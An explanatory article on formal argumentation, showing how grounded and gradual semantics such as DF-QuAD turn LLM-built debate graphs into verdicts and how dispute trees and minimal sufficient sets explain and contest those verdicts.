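# Explaining and contesting debate verdicts computed by formal argumentation

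## How a formal rule turns a debate into a verdict

Formal argumentation is a field of logic and artificial intelligence that studies which claims to accept after a debate. Its researchers represent the debate as a graph in which each argument is a point and an arrow runs from each objection to the argument it objects to. They then apply a fixed mathematical rule, called a semantics, that uses the arrows to determine which arguments to accept. Two people who apply the same rule to the same graph get the same answer, and either can trace the arrows back to see why.

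For decades people had to prepare these graphs by hand, and *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) attributes the field's limited practical use to that need for structured input. Large language models (LLMs), systems trained to produce text, have changed this. One LLM can argue for a claim and another against it, and a formal rule can decide the outcome without a person reading every exchange. Anyone who depends on the result will want to know why it came out as it did, and what to do if it looks wrong. The calculation behind such a verdict is small enough to work through on paper.

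### Arguments, attacks and the last word

Most of the field goes back to Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. The paper opens with two people, whose countries are at war, arguing over who is blocking negotiations. The first says that his government cannot negotiate with a government that does not recognise it. The second replies that the lack of recognition is mutual, so neither is ahead. The first then says that the other government is a terrorist government, which would excuse his own government's failure to recognise it. If the exchange stops there, he wins. Dung wanted to give a mathematical account of the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best.

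Dung defines an argument graph as a set of arguments and a relation that lists which argument attacks which. The arguments have no inner structure, so only what an argument attacks and what attacks it matter.

Suppose two AI systems debate whether a change to a company's software is safe to release. The first system puts forward arguments a, c, d and f, and the second puts forward b and e.

| Argument | Content | Attacks |
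|---|---|---|
| a | The change is safe, because the tests pass | |
| b | The tests miss the payment module | a |
| c | Engineers tested payments by hand | b |
| d | The change cannot reach the payment module | b |
| e | A similar change caused an outage | a |
| f | That outage had another cause | e |

The verdict on a rests on three definitions. A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks a member. A set *defends* an argument if every attacker of that argument is attacked by some member of the set. A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. The set {b, e} is conflict-free, since the two objections do not attack each other, but it is not admissible, because neither attacks c, which attacks b. The set {a, c, d} is not admissible either, because no member attacks e. The set {a, c, f} is admissible, since c attacks b and f attacks e.

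A graph can have many admissible sets, and they can contradict one another, so admissibility alone does not give a verdict. Dung's most cautious way of getting one is the *grounded extension*. Define a function F that takes any set of arguments S and returns all the arguments that S defends. Start from the empty set and apply F over and over:

1. F(∅) = {c, d, f}. The empty set defends only arguments that have no attackers at all.
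2. F({c, d, f}) = {a, c, d, f}. Both attackers of a now have an answer, b from c and d, and e from f.
3. F({a, c, d, f}) = {a, c, d, f}. Nothing changes, so the process stops.

The grounded extension is {a, c, d, f}, and the verdict is that the change is safe. Adding arguments to a set never reduces what it defends, so the sets in this sequence can only grow, and in a finite graph they must stop growing. Every graph has exactly one smallest set that F returns unchanged, and the sequence stops there. In Dung's quarrel, the procedure first adds the charge of terrorism, because nobody answers it, and then the opening argument, which the charge defends.

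Sometimes the grounded extension is empty. In a well-known puzzle, Richard Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker, and not a pacifist because he is a Republican. Each argument attacks the other, neither is free of attackers, and so F(∅) = ∅. The grounded rule takes no side. It can be cautious to a degree that some people will find excessive, as a fragment of an example by Jha, Belardinelli and Toni (2019), in *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory*, brings out. Two arguments x and y attack each other, and y also attacks itself. The only thing against x is an argument that undermines itself, yet the grounded rule still leaves x out, since nothing outside the pair answers y. A *preferred extension*, which is an admissible set that cannot grow any further, would include x. (Jha and colleagues also describe how to replay such a verdict as a game between a proponent and an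 opponent, in what the field calls a dispute tree.)

The debate about the software has no circles of attack, so it raises none of these difficulties, and the grounded rule sorts every argument into accepted or defeated. The rule cannot check whether anybody tested payments by hand. It accepts c because c has no attackers, and it would still do so if c were a fabrication that the second system failed to notice. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) describes argument graphs as well suited to judging overall acceptability, but less suited to judging whether a single premise is plausible or a single inference is strong, which often takes common sense.

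### Strengths instead of yes and no

The grounded rule also treats every attack alike, however strong or weak. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026), a study of persuasion in online discussions, gives this as the reason for using *gradual semantics*, a family of rules that assign each argument a number. Each argument starts with a *base score*, usually between 0 and 1, which is its strength before the rest of the debate is considered. The rule then takes the argument's attackers and supporters into account to calculate a *final strength*. Support is a second kind of link, used when one argument backs another, and some versions also give each link a weight.

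One of the most widely used gradual rules is DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*, designed it to repair an earlier rule whose scores could jump suddenly. Their example is a choice between two ways of controlling the ventilation in a dining room. After some arguments in favour of each, user control scored 0.950 and building-management control 0.925. An objection that careless users can cause losses then lowered user control's score to 0.675 under the earlier rule, but only to 0.850 under DF-QuAD. User control lost its lead either way, but Rago, Toni and colleagues thought the larger drop was out of proportion for engineering design, though they allowed that it might suit other settings, such as online democracy.

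DF-QuAD has two steps. It first combines the strengths v₁, v₂, … of all the attackers of an argument into a single number:

v_a = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…

It does the same for the supporters to get v_s, and either number is 0 if there is nothing to combine. Extra attackers therefore push v_a towards 1 but never past it. The second step moves the base score v₀ up or down according to which side is stronger:

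- if v_a ≥ v_s, the final strength is v₀ − v₀(v_a − v_s);
- if v_s > v_a, the final strength is v₀ + (1 − v₀)(v_s − v_a).

So attackers remove a share of the score an argument has, and supporters add a share of the score it lacks. The calculation starts from the arguments with no attackers or supporters and works towards the claim, so the graph must have no cycles. In *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, Rago, Čyras and Toni produced a version for graphs with cycles, with every base score fixed at 0.5. They conjectured, but did not prove, that the strengths always have a unique solution.

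Now give a, the claim about the software, a base score of 0.8 and the other five arguments 0.5 each.

1. Nothing attacks c, d or f, so each stays at 0.5.
2. For b, the two attackers combine to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Its final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.125.
3. For e, the single attacker counts for 0.5. Its final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
4. For a, the attackers b and e combine to 1 − 0.875 × 0.75 ≈ 0.344. Its final strength is 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.344 ≈ 0.525.

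With a threshold of 0.5, the change narrowly counts as safe. If argument a instead starts at 0.5 like all the others, the same steps leave it at 0.328, and the verdict becomes "not safe". The grounded rule accepts a on the same graph.

The disagreement comes from how the two rules treat a defeated objection. Under the grounded rule, b has no effect once c has answered it. Under DF-QuAD, b is only weakened, and the remaining strength of b and e still takes about a third off a's base score. Rago and colleagues found that the two approaches agree when there are no supporters and every base score is 1. DF-QuAD then gives 1 to each argument in the grounded extension and 0 to all the others, so an answered objection keeps no strength. With any lower base scores, some of its strength remains.

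Another reason a does so badly from 0.5 has little to do with the merits of the debate. In a graph with only attacks, no argument can end above its base score. A claim that starts at 0.5 stays there only if both of its attackers fall to exactly 0. To clear the threshold against these attackers, a has to start above roughly 0.762. The verdict therefore depends heavily on the base score that someone, or some system, chose for a before the calculation began.

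The choice of gradual rule matters too. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) names DF-QuAD and the *quadratic energy* rule as two of the most popular. The quadratic energy rule adds up the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers' to get a total E. It then moves the argument's strength from its base score by the fraction E²/(1 + E²) of the distance to 1 if E is positive, or to 0 if E is negative. A single attacker of strength 1 reduces its target's strength to 0 under DF-QuAD but only halves it under quadratic energy. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) compares several such rules and reports that their sensitivity to base scores differs substantially, with DF-QuAD more sensitive than quadratic energy. On the software debate, with all other base scores at 0.5, the rules give the following results.

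| Rule | Base score of a | Final strength of a | Verdict at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | none | none | accepted |
| DF-QuAD | 0.8 | 0.525 | accepted |
| DF-QuAD | 0.75 | 0.492 | rejected |
| DF-QuAD | 0.5 | 0.328 | rejected |
| Quadratic energy | 0.8 | 0.562 | accepted |
| Quadratic energy | 0.75 | 0.527 | accepted |
| Quadratic energy | 0.5 | 0.351 | rejected |

At a base score of 0.75, the two gradual rules give different results for the same debate, even though its wording has not changed. The rules differ in how much weight they give to an objection that has been answered, and the debate itself does not settle which weighting is right. The difference in results therefore does not show that either rule is faulty.

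### Where the language model comes in

The calculation is only one part of a computed verdict. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) describes a four-step workflow shared by existing methods that combine LLMs with argument graphs. The first step builds the graph by producing the arguments and deciding which ones attack or support which others. The second step scores the graph. A semantics then computes acceptance or strength, and the last step turns that result into an answer.

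An LLM commonly builds the argument graph and often scores the arguments as well. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl et al., 2024), an LLM writes arguments for and against a claim, and an LLM also assigns their base scores. DF-QuAD then calculates the claim's final score by arithmetic, without an LLM, so the same scored graph always produces the same number. The answer is "true" if the final score is above 0.5, a threshold that Freedman and colleagues chose as suitable for the task and did not tune. Some other methods hand the accepted arguments back to an LLM and let it give the answer, which can then differ from the formal result.

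Calling a computed verdict deterministic describes only how it is calculated from the attacks. *Rashomon Memory* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents in which LLMs, each prompted to take a different perspective, criticise one another's proposals. The grounded extension, which is unique for a given set of attacks, determines which proposals survive. The prompts tell the LLMs to attack only when they have a genuine reason, but whether they reliably comply is an empirical question, as the paper acknowledges.

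How the builder draws the graph can matter as much as the choice of rule. Argument a, "the change is safe, because the tests pass", combines a claim and a reason. Another builder might make "the change is safe" the claim and "the tests pass" a separate argument supporting it. Then b would naturally attack the supporting argument, since b is a complaint about the tests, while e would still attack the claim. With every base score at 0.5, the supporting argument ends at 0.4375 after the attack from b, e ends at 0.25 as before, and the claim rises to 0.594, so the change counts as safe. When the claim and its reason were one argument, the same base scores gave 0.328 and a rejection.

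The builder can also choose how to represent a contradiction. In Dung's version of the Nixon puzzle, each argument attacks the other, so the grounded rule accepts neither. One method by Han and colleagues draws an attack from the more credible of two contradictory pieces of evidence to the less credible one. If the two are equally credible, the method draws no attack between them, and the grounded rule accepts both if nothing else attacks either piece.

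Bąba and Chudziak (2026) report in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* that the checker of an LLM-built argument graph is almost always another LLM, and that some systems compute verdicts from such graphs without any check on the base scores or on which links are attacks and which are supports. They tested an LLM reviewer on 112 short texts for which people had already drawn the correct graphs. When they planted structural faults, such as a missing field or a link to an argument that did not exist, the reviewer caught nearly all of them. It also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and on about 6 per cent of the correct graphs its judgement varied across three identical requests. An ordinary program can check for structural faults exactly, in about a millisecond. No program can decide exactly whether a graph fits the text, so Bąba and Chudziak would keep the LLM for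 that task, with people as the last resort. The graphs in their test had ten points at most, so the reviewer's detection rate may not carry over to long debates.

Their reviewer mistook premises that block an argument for premises that support it, which is an easy and harmful mistake to make. If a builder made the same mistake with the link from d to b, d would support the objection it was meant to rebut. With a at 0.8, b would end at 0.5 instead of 0.125, and a would fall from 0.525 to 0.3.

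The base scores are even harder to check, since there is often no correct value to compare them with. *Have You Been Convinced?* calls the choice of base scores critical and underexplored. Freedman and colleagues regard these scores as quite subjective and expect that people would differ widely over the score of any one argument. They judge an LLM's scores by whether the final answers are correct. That is a reasonable test of a whole system over many claims, but it offers little help to someone who wants to know whether a score of 0.8 behind a single verdict was too high.

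### Explaining, contesting and overseeing a verdict

An explanation tells a person how the system reached its verdict, and it is faithful if it shows what the system actually computed. Freedman and colleagues stress that argument graphs have an advantage here, because the rule runs on the graph itself. The graph therefore cannot misrepresent the computation in the way that an LLM's written account of its own reasoning can. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define contestation as starting from the presumption that a decision may be incorrect and looking for evidence to overturn it. With an argument graph, a person contests the verdict by changing an argument, a link or a score, and the rule runs again. In an example from Vasileiou and colleagues, a physician adds that a patient should not take the recommended drug,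 after which the solver recomputes the whole graph and may reverse the recommendation. Oversight is the wider duty that explanation and contestation are supposed to serve. A checklist in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) describes it as active review, validation or challenge of a system's outputs, and says people should be able to pause, override or reverse automated decisions.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) observes that few who link explanation to contestation have spelled out what it means for an explanation to enable a challenge. Freiesleben and colleagues go further and argue that standard explanations of machine-learning decisions give poor grounds for one. Learning which change to a loan application would have altered the outcome may reveal that the model errs somewhere among similar cases, but it does not establish that the model erred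 in this one. They think a decision should be overturned because of wrong information about the case, evidence that the system neglected, or a conflict between equally well-supported models. These grounds have fairly close counterparts in an argument graph: a false argument, a missing one, and two defensible rules that disagree, as DF-QuAD and quadratic energy do when a starts at 0.75.

People can also recompute a verdict simply because they want a different one. Rago and colleagues showed that a user can work backwards from a desired ranking to the scores that would produce it. In the ventilation example, lowering the base score of the objection about careless users to 0.05 makes the two options tie. They noted that working backwards in this way is undesirable wherever manipulation could be a problem.

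Oversight is harder than the other two because the person has to notice that something is wrong. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that people treat human review as protection against system error without examining closely enough what the review consists of, even though the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight. Vasileiou and colleagues are enthusiastic about argument graphs, but they list how easily people can find and correct mistakes in them as an open question. Suppose the software change can reach the payment module after all, so d is false. An explanation of the 0.525 can be faithful and still contain d. An engineer who knows the code might delete d, and DF-QuAD would then lower a to 0.45 and reject the claim. Under the grounded rule, deleting d would not change the verdict, because c still attacks b.

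## Dispute trees, which answer every objection to a claim

The grounded extension of the software debate, {a, c, d, f}, lists the arguments that survived but does not show which argument answered which objection. For a debate with hundreds of arguments, such a list would be of little use. A dispute tree arranges the relevant arguments as a contest between an imaginary proponent, who defends the claim, and an imaginary opponent, who raises every objection in the graph.

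Dung, Kowalski and Toni (2005) introduced dispute trees in *Dialectic proof procedures for assumption-based, admissible argumentation* as a method for finding out whether a claim can be defended at all, not as a way to explain the answer. They worked in assumption-based argumentation, a version of the theory in which each argument applies rules to a set of assumptions and an attack targets one of those assumptions. The tree represents a winning strategy against an ideal opponent.

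A program can find such a strategy without leaving a readable record of it. In *A generalised framework for dispute derivations in assumption-based argumentation*, Toni (2013) criticizes existing procedures for keeping track of assumptions but losing the arguments and attacks, which a medical system, for example, needs to justify its advice. Toni extended the procedures to also output the structure of the dispute. Fan and Toni (2015) made explanation the main purpose in *On Computing Explanations in Argumentation*. They observe that a semantics determines which sets of arguments are good, while a person often wants to know why one particular argument is good.

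### Building the tree

The construction has three rules.

1. The root is the claim, and it belongs to the proponent.
2. Under each of the proponent's arguments go all the arguments that attack it. These belong to the opponent.
3. Under each of the opponent's arguments goes exactly one argument that attacks it. This belongs to the proponent.

The rules deliberately treat the players unequally. A defence must answer every objection, but one good reply to each is enough. Dung and colleagues point out that the finished tree therefore leaves out the search for replies, including the others that would have worked and the attempts that failed.

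In the software debate, the proponent's only choice is whether to answer b with c or with d, so there are two trees.

| Objection to a | Reply in the first tree | Reply in the second tree |
|---|---|---|
| b: the tests miss the payment module | c: engineers tested payments by hand | d: the change cannot reach the payment module |
| e: a similar change caused an outage | f: that outage had another cause | f: that outage had another cause |

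Suppose an engineer sees only the first tree and knows that the hand tests skipped refunds. The engineer adds this as a new argument, g, which attacks c, and the system reruns the rule. The grounded extension is now {a, d, f, g}. The verdict is unchanged because d still answers b. The correction was sound and the system took it into account, but it will probably look to the engineer as if the system ignored it. Refuting f would have invalidated both trees and defeated the claim, since nothing else answers e. The first tree alone doesn't show that f matters more than c.

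One remedy is to show all the admissible trees for a claim, which Fan and Toni call a dispute forest. In their example, an agent chooses student accommodation in London, and the opponent asks, for each of two hotels, why the agent did not choose it. The first hotel is neither cheap nor quiet. The second is not cheap and is fully booked. Each question has two possible answers, so the forest has four trees, one of which rules out both hotels with the same reply, that neither is cheap. The forest also shows which small sets of arguments suffice to defend the claim.

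### What a tree proves

Whether a tree proves anything depends on which arguments it contains and whether it ends. Toni, restating results that Dung, Mancarella and Toni published in 2007, uses two tests:

- a tree is *admissible* if no argument appears on both sides;
- a tree is *grounded* if it is finite.

The proponent's arguments in a tree form its *defence set*. The defence set of an admissible tree is an admissible set, and the defence set of a grounded tree lies inside the grounded extension. Conversely, every argument in an admissible set has an admissible tree, and if the graph is finite, every argument in the grounded extension has a finite one.

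The grounded procedure accepts the root of any finite dispute tree. Every branch of such a tree ends with one of the proponent's arguments, because an opponent's argument at the end would have no reply and would break the third rule. No argument attacks these final arguments, so the procedure accepts them in its first round. It accepts the proponent's arguments further up in later rounds, once it has accepted a reply to each of their attackers, and eventually it accepts the root. Dung and colleagues also proved that a tree without endless branches never has the same argument on both sides, so a program need not check for that separately.

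The two tests can give different results when arguments attack each other in a circle. Let x and y attack each other, as the Quaker and Republican arguments about Nixon do. In a tree for x, the opponent's only move is y, the proponent's only reply is x, the opponent moves y again, and so on forever. The proponent uses only x and the opponent only y, so the tree is admissible, and its defence set {x} is an admissible set. But the tree never ends, and x has no other tree, so the grounded extension does not contain x.

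Swapping x and y gives an equally good tree for y. Dung and colleagues call the admissible standard credulous because two parties can each defend beliefs that contradict the other's. Someone judging a debate between two AI systems could see every objection answered in the tree for x and never learn that the other side has an equally complete tree.

Toni describes a standard in between. A tree is *ideal* if it is admissible and none of the opponent's arguments has an admissible tree of its own. The tree for x is not ideal, because y has an admissible tree. In the variant where y also attacks itself, any tree that starts from y has y on both sides, so it is not admissible. The tree for x is then ideal, although it is still infinite and the grounded rule does not accept x.

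A claim can have both successful and failed dispute trees. In an example from Jha and colleagues, a claim p has one attacker, q. Two arguments, r and s, attack q and also attack each other, and t attacks s. If the proponent answers q with s, the opponent plays t, and the proponent has no reply. If the proponent answers q with r, the opponent plays s. The proponent can then repeat r endlessly, which gives an admissible tree, or play t, which ends the dispute and gives a grounded tree. So a claim with a failed tree may still hold, and a claim with an infinite tree may still be in the grounded extension.

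*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) lists existence, correctness and relevance among the properties that such theorems can guarantee. This means that an explanation exists, that it establishes the status of the claim, and that every argument in it bears on the claim. A relevant argument may still be unnecessary. Argument c, for example, is relevant to the verdict on the software, but the verdict would be the same without it. Correctness means only that the explanation is correct about the graph, which may contain fabrications. Neither tree includes objections that both systems missed, so "every objection" means every objection that the builder put into the graph and linked properly.

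The guarantees also apply only to rules that accept or reject arguments, not to gradual rules such as DF-QuAD. The first tree can't explain why DF-QuAD accepts a with a final strength of 0.525, because it leaves out d, the second reply to b. Without d, the claim reaches only 0.45 and loses. Čyras, Kampik and Weng (2022) have proposed quantitative dispute trees for gradual rules, which are meant to explain how an argument gets from its base score to its final strength.

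### Explaining a rejection

A rejected claim has no winning strategy to show. In *On Explanations for Non-Acceptable Arguments*, Fan and Toni (2015) therefore relax the third rule, so that an opponent's argument may go unanswered, and ask what would have to be removed to make the claim admissible. If nobody had put forward f in the software debate, objection e would be unanswered. Either e or its attack on a would then explain the rejection.

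Removing arguments and removing attacks do not always have the same effect. Suppose that u and v both attack a claim and also attack each other. Removing only one of the two arguments leaves the other's attack on the claim unanswered, so both must be removed. Removing only the attack from v on the claim is enough, however, because v then defends the claim against u. Fan and Toni think the list of arguments is more useful to somebody who wants to argue back. New counterarguments against everything on that list will make the claim acceptable, but a new counterargument against v alone will not, since it defeats the only argument that attacks u.

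The choice between c and d also causes trouble here. In the full software debate, which includes f, the engineer's g attacks c. The second system now adds h, the argument that the test notes and the code map both describe an older version of the software, which attacks both c and d. Nothing answers h, so b stands and the grounded rule rejects a. If the tree uses c to answer b, g and h both go unanswered and both seem to need refuting, whereas if it uses d, only h goes unanswered. Refuting h is enough, so an engineer who has only the first tree may waste a day on refunds.

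Fan and Toni use an example of this shape to show that finding a truly minimal explanation requires all the trees for the claim, which they concede may require too much computation. They suggest settling for the smallest repair within a single tree. They also decline to rank the minimal explanations. Removing either b or h would rescue a, and one could argue that h is the root of the problem or that h no longer matters once b is removed.

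A *maximal* tree is simpler. The proponent replies wherever the graph contains a reply, so any branch that the opponent wins ends in an unattacked objection. Čyras and colleagues say that, for graphs without cycles, such a tree explains why the grounded rule rejects a claim and indicates which arguments someone would need to counter. Countering all of them rescues the claim, but countering only some may be enough, as in the example with g.

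Schulz and Toni (2014), in *Justifying Answer Sets using Argumentation*, give the example of Dr Smith, an eye doctor who intends to recommend laser surgery to Peter, a short-sighted student. The doctor's decision-support program recommends an intraocular lens instead, but outputs only a list of conclusions. Schulz and Toni translate the program's rules into arguments and build "attack trees", which are closely related to dispute trees but cover rejected conclusions as well as accepted ones. An attack tree for the surgery can show that the argument for it rests on the assumption that Peter is not short of money. Another argument attacks that assumption because Peter is a student and nothing in the program indicates that his parents are rich.

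This gives Dr Smith a specific fact to check. If he knows that the parents are rich, he can add that fact, and the attack disappears. The explanation correctly identified what was blocking surgery, but removing the obstacle does not make surgery the only solution. The program's rule for surgery applies only if Peter is not getting a corrective lens, and its rule for corrective lenses applies only if he is not having surgery. The two treatments now attack each other, as x and y do, so the program has two solutions, one with each treatment.

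### Large trees and shorter explanations

The trees so far are small, but trees grow quickly once each argument has several attackers, because the construction copies an argument every time it comes up. For example, a claim might have two objections, two arguments that reply to them, two further objections that each attack both replies, and so on, through ten layers of objections and ten layers of replies. The graph has 1 + 10 × 2 + 10 × 2 = 41 arguments. In the tree, each of the proponent's arguments has two objections under it, except in the last layer, and every objection has one reply. The number of branches doubles with each layer of objections and reaches 2¹⁰ = 1,024, giving the tree 4,093 nodes in total.

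The grounded procedure accepts the claim in this graph after eleven rounds, so reaching the verdict takes little computation, although the full explanation is enormous. Showing every possible tree would be impractical. If both replies in a layer work against both objections above them, even a proponent who always gives the same reply to the same objection has 2²⁰ trees to choose from, more than a million.

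Most of the 4,093 nodes are repetition, and a program can avoid much of it. The procedures that Toni describes record which assumptions the proponent has already defended and which of the opponent's assumptions it has already defeated, and do not work through them again. A display could similarly develop each argument once and refer back to it afterwards, which would leave at most 41 full entries. The rule for skipping repeats has to suit the semantics. In the example of x and y, a program that marked y as defeated after the first reply would stop there and report success, which is correct for admissibility but wrong for the grounded extension.

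Another way to save space is to show only part of the graph. Čyras and colleagues mention explanations that consist of selected branches, paths or cycles. Someone with one doubt about the claim may want to see only one branch. But that branch cannot establish that the claim is accepted, because the opponent may have an unanswered objection on a branch that is not shown.

Dispute trees can also be put into words. Čyras and colleagues present one as a dialogue, and the first software tree can be read the same way. The proponent claims that the change is safe. The opponent objects that the tests miss the payment module, and the proponent replies that engineers tested payments by hand. The opponent then brings up the outage, the proponent replies that it had another cause, and the opponent has no further objection. A fixed pattern of sentences like this adds nothing to the tree and is as faithful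 as the tree itself. An LLM would write it more gracefully, but somebody would have to check its text against the tree.

Cerutti, Toniolo and Norman (2017), in *On Natural Language Generation of Formal Argumentation*, favour text over diagrams because people often need considerable training to use argument graphs well. They list four possible aims for such a text: to present one argument, present the whole network, explain why one argument is accepted or rejected, or explain the accepted sets. They consider deciding what to communicate among the hardest parts of generating text. For the third aim, a dispute tree settles much of that decision because it fixes which arguments appear and which reply answers which objection. Ho and Schlobach (2025), in *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation*, use dialogues both to compute and to explain answers from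 knowledge bases that contain contradictions, including contradictions that involve more than two statements.

These proofs do not show whether readers understand the result. Fan and Toni left experiments with real users to future work in their paper on rejected claims. A separate body of research tests whether people can use argument graphs to catch wrong answers.

The shortest explanations leave out the dispute. In *Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations*, Fan and Toni (2022) imagine a financial adviser who recommends bonds to a client. An *argumentative* explanation, which they draw from a dispute tree, has the proponent argue for bonds, the opponent question whether bonds offer stability and low risk, and the proponent show that they offer both. A *lean* explanation just states that bonds meet the goals of stability and low risk. Fan and Toni prove that the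 lean explanation can be obtained from the argumentative one, so the two cannot conflict. They intend the lean explanation for people who do not need, or do not care, to know how the system chooses. For the software, the lean explanation would be that the tests pass, that engineers tested payments by hand, and that the earlier outage had another cause. It would omit the objections, so readers could not tell what each reply was for.

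The lean version also leaves out the standard that the system applied. Fan and Toni consider several, including one that requires a good decision to meet every goal and another that only requires it to meet a goal that no alternative meets. The sentence about bonds would be the same under either standard. A client can use it to dispute whether bonds are low-risk, but a client who wants to dispute the standard would need the longer explanation to find out what it is.

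## The smallest sets of arguments that explain a verdict

A dispute tree shows which argument answers which objection, but a reader in a hurry may prefer a plain list of the arguments that the verdict depends on. That could mean a group of arguments sufficient to secure a claim, or the single arguments necessary for it. *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (Borg and Bex, 2020) defines both ideas, starting from an observation in the social sciences that people choose among possible explanations by simplicity, necessity and sufficiency.

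### What is enough and what is indispensable

For the acceptance of a claim, Borg and Bex use these definitions:

- An argument is *relevant* if it attacks or defends the claim, directly or through a chain of attacks, and does not attack itself.
- A set is *sufficient* if all its members are relevant, no member attacks another, and the set answers every attacker of the claim.
- An argument is *necessary* if it is relevant and every admissible set that contains the claim also contains that argument.
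- A sufficient set is *minimal* if it contains no smaller sufficient set.

*Beyond But-for Test* (Liu, Shao and Liao, 2026) restates sufficiency so that the set must defend its own members as well as the claim. This version is safer. If the engineer adds g, the point about refunds that attacks c, the set {c, f} still defends a against both objections, but it does not defend c against g.

In the original software debate, the sufficient sets for a are {c, f}, {d, f} and {c, d, f}, and the first two are minimal. Apart from a itself, only f is necessary. Argument c is not necessary, because {a, d, f} is admissible without it.

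To overturn the verdict, a challenger has to break every minimal sufficient set. Defeating f breaks both. Defeating c alone leaves {d, f} intact, so a challenger who does not defeat f must defeat both c and d, as h does. A defender of the claim, by contrast, can rely on just c and f.

Liu and colleagues work out the challenger's list directly. They criticise earlier methods for relying on what they call the but-for test, which changes the status of one argument at a time and checks whether the verdict changes. In the software debate, that test would find f but neither c nor d, because changing only one of those two would not change the verdict. Liu and colleagues allow several arguments to change at once, so their method also finds the pair {c, d}.

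Their paper also describes a pattern, preemption, in which refuting a necessary argument doesn't change the verdict. Suppose the only objection to a release is that nobody tested payments. Friday's test report answers the objection and also invalidates Monday's report, which would otherwise have answered it. Friday's report is necessary by Borg and Bex's definition, since no admissible set can include Monday's. But if an engineer proves that Friday's test never took place, this reinstates Monday's report, and the claim is still accepted. Liu and colleagues still count Friday's report as a cause of the verdict, because they keep Monday's report at its actual status, rejected, when they check whether Friday's report is a cause. This explains well why the system accepted the claim, but it doesn't help much with changing the result.

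The definition of necessity can also miss an argument that matters. Suppose x and y attack each other, y attacks the claim, and z attacks y. Both {x} and {z} are minimal sufficient sets, so neither x nor z is necessary. Under the grounded rule, however, the claim is still accepted if x is defeated but not if z is defeated, because the conflict between x and y is then unresolved. The mismatch arises because Borg and Bex define necessity through admissible sets, whichever semantics produced the verdict. For a grounded verdict, the reliable check is to defeat the argument and run the rule again, which is quick.

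### The arguments behind a rejection

For a rejected claim, Borg and Bex call an argument necessary if it is relevant and the claim becomes accepted once that argument is removed. Any direct attacker is sufficient for the rejection. An indirect attacker is sufficient if no other argument interferes with the chain of attacks it relies on. Otherwise, a set containing the indirect attacker is sufficient if it also defeats every interfering argument.

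After both g and h have joined the software debate, the grounded rule rejects a. By these definitions {b}, {e} and {h} are each sufficient, but {g} is not, because g does not stop d from defeating b. {e} is sufficient even though f defeats e, because the definition requires only that e would be enough if it were accepted. Necessity is more useful here, since only b and h are necessary and an engineer can therefore ignore g. But when two objections stand independently, no argument is necessary. If f were also missing, b and e would each keep a out, and removing any single argument would not get a accepted.

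*Explaining Non-Acceptability in Abstract Argumentation* (Saribatur, Wallner and Woltran, 2020) sets a stricter standard. A set of arguments explains why a claim is rejected if the claim is never accepted in any graph made up of that set, some, all or none of the other arguments, and the original attacks among them. For example, suppose argument 1 attacks 2, 2 attacks 3, and 3 attacks 4. The set {3} does not explain why 4 is rejected, because 4 is accepted in the graph containing only 2, 3 and 4, where 2 defeats 3. The set {1, 3} does explain it, because 1 defeats 2 in every graph that includes 2.

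By this standard, the only minimal explanation for the rejection of a is {b, h}, where b is the objection that stands and h is the argument that defends it. This set leaves out both g and the defeated e. Larger graphs can have more than one minimal explanation. In a nine-argument example from Saribatur and colleagues, two sets of three arguments explain the same rejection and share only one argument.

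Niskanen and Järvisalo (2020), in *Smallest Explanations and Diagnoses of Rejection in Abstract Argumentation*, pair such explanations with *diagnoses*, sets of arguments whose removal makes the claim acceptable. Fan and Toni proposed the same kind of repair, and the smallest diagnoses for a are again {b} and {h}.

### Strong explanations

*Strong Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (Ulbricht and Wallner, 2021) applies the same standard to acceptance. A set is a *strong explanation* if the claim remains acceptable no matter which of the other arguments in the graph are put back. In the original software debate, the minimal strong explanations are {a, c, f} and {a, d, f}, which are the minimal sufficient sets with the claim added.

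Strong explanations can also be shorter than any defence of the claim. Ulbricht and Wallner imagine a debate in 2020 about holding a conference online.

| Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Proposal: meet online, to avoid spreading infection | |
| Experience: meeting online is not the same | Proposal |
| Timing: true in general, but not in 2020 | Experience |
| Flying: all this flying harms the environment | Experience, Timing |
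| Scale: such a small community has little effect on the climate | Flying |

The only admissible set that contains Proposal also contains Timing and Scale. Yet Proposal and Timing alone form a strong explanation, because if Flying enters the debate and defeats Timing, it also defeats Experience, and Proposal is still accepted. Leaving out Scale shortens the explanation by one argument, but the reader no longer learns that anyone disputed Timing or how it was defended. In a graph with Flying but without Scale, Proposal would still be accepted, but for a different reason from the one the explanation gives.

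The guarantee covers only arguments already in the graph. The set {a, c, f} stops being a strong explanation once the engineer adds g. People often contest a verdict by adding something new, so the word "strong" suggests a broader guarantee than they get.

A minimal strong explanation can even contain arguments that attack each other, in which case nobody could defend it as a single position. In a seven-argument example, one part of the set accounts for the verdict when a certain argument is present, and another part does when that argument is absent. Ulbricht and Wallner later began extending the approach to arguments built from premises and rules, in *Strongly Accepting Subframeworks*.

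### How hard the sets are to find

Checking that {a, c, f} is a strong explanation means considering the eight subsets of {b, d, e} that could be put back. With a hundred other arguments, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰. Good programs do not list them all, but the theoretical results make it unlikely that any method is fast in every case.

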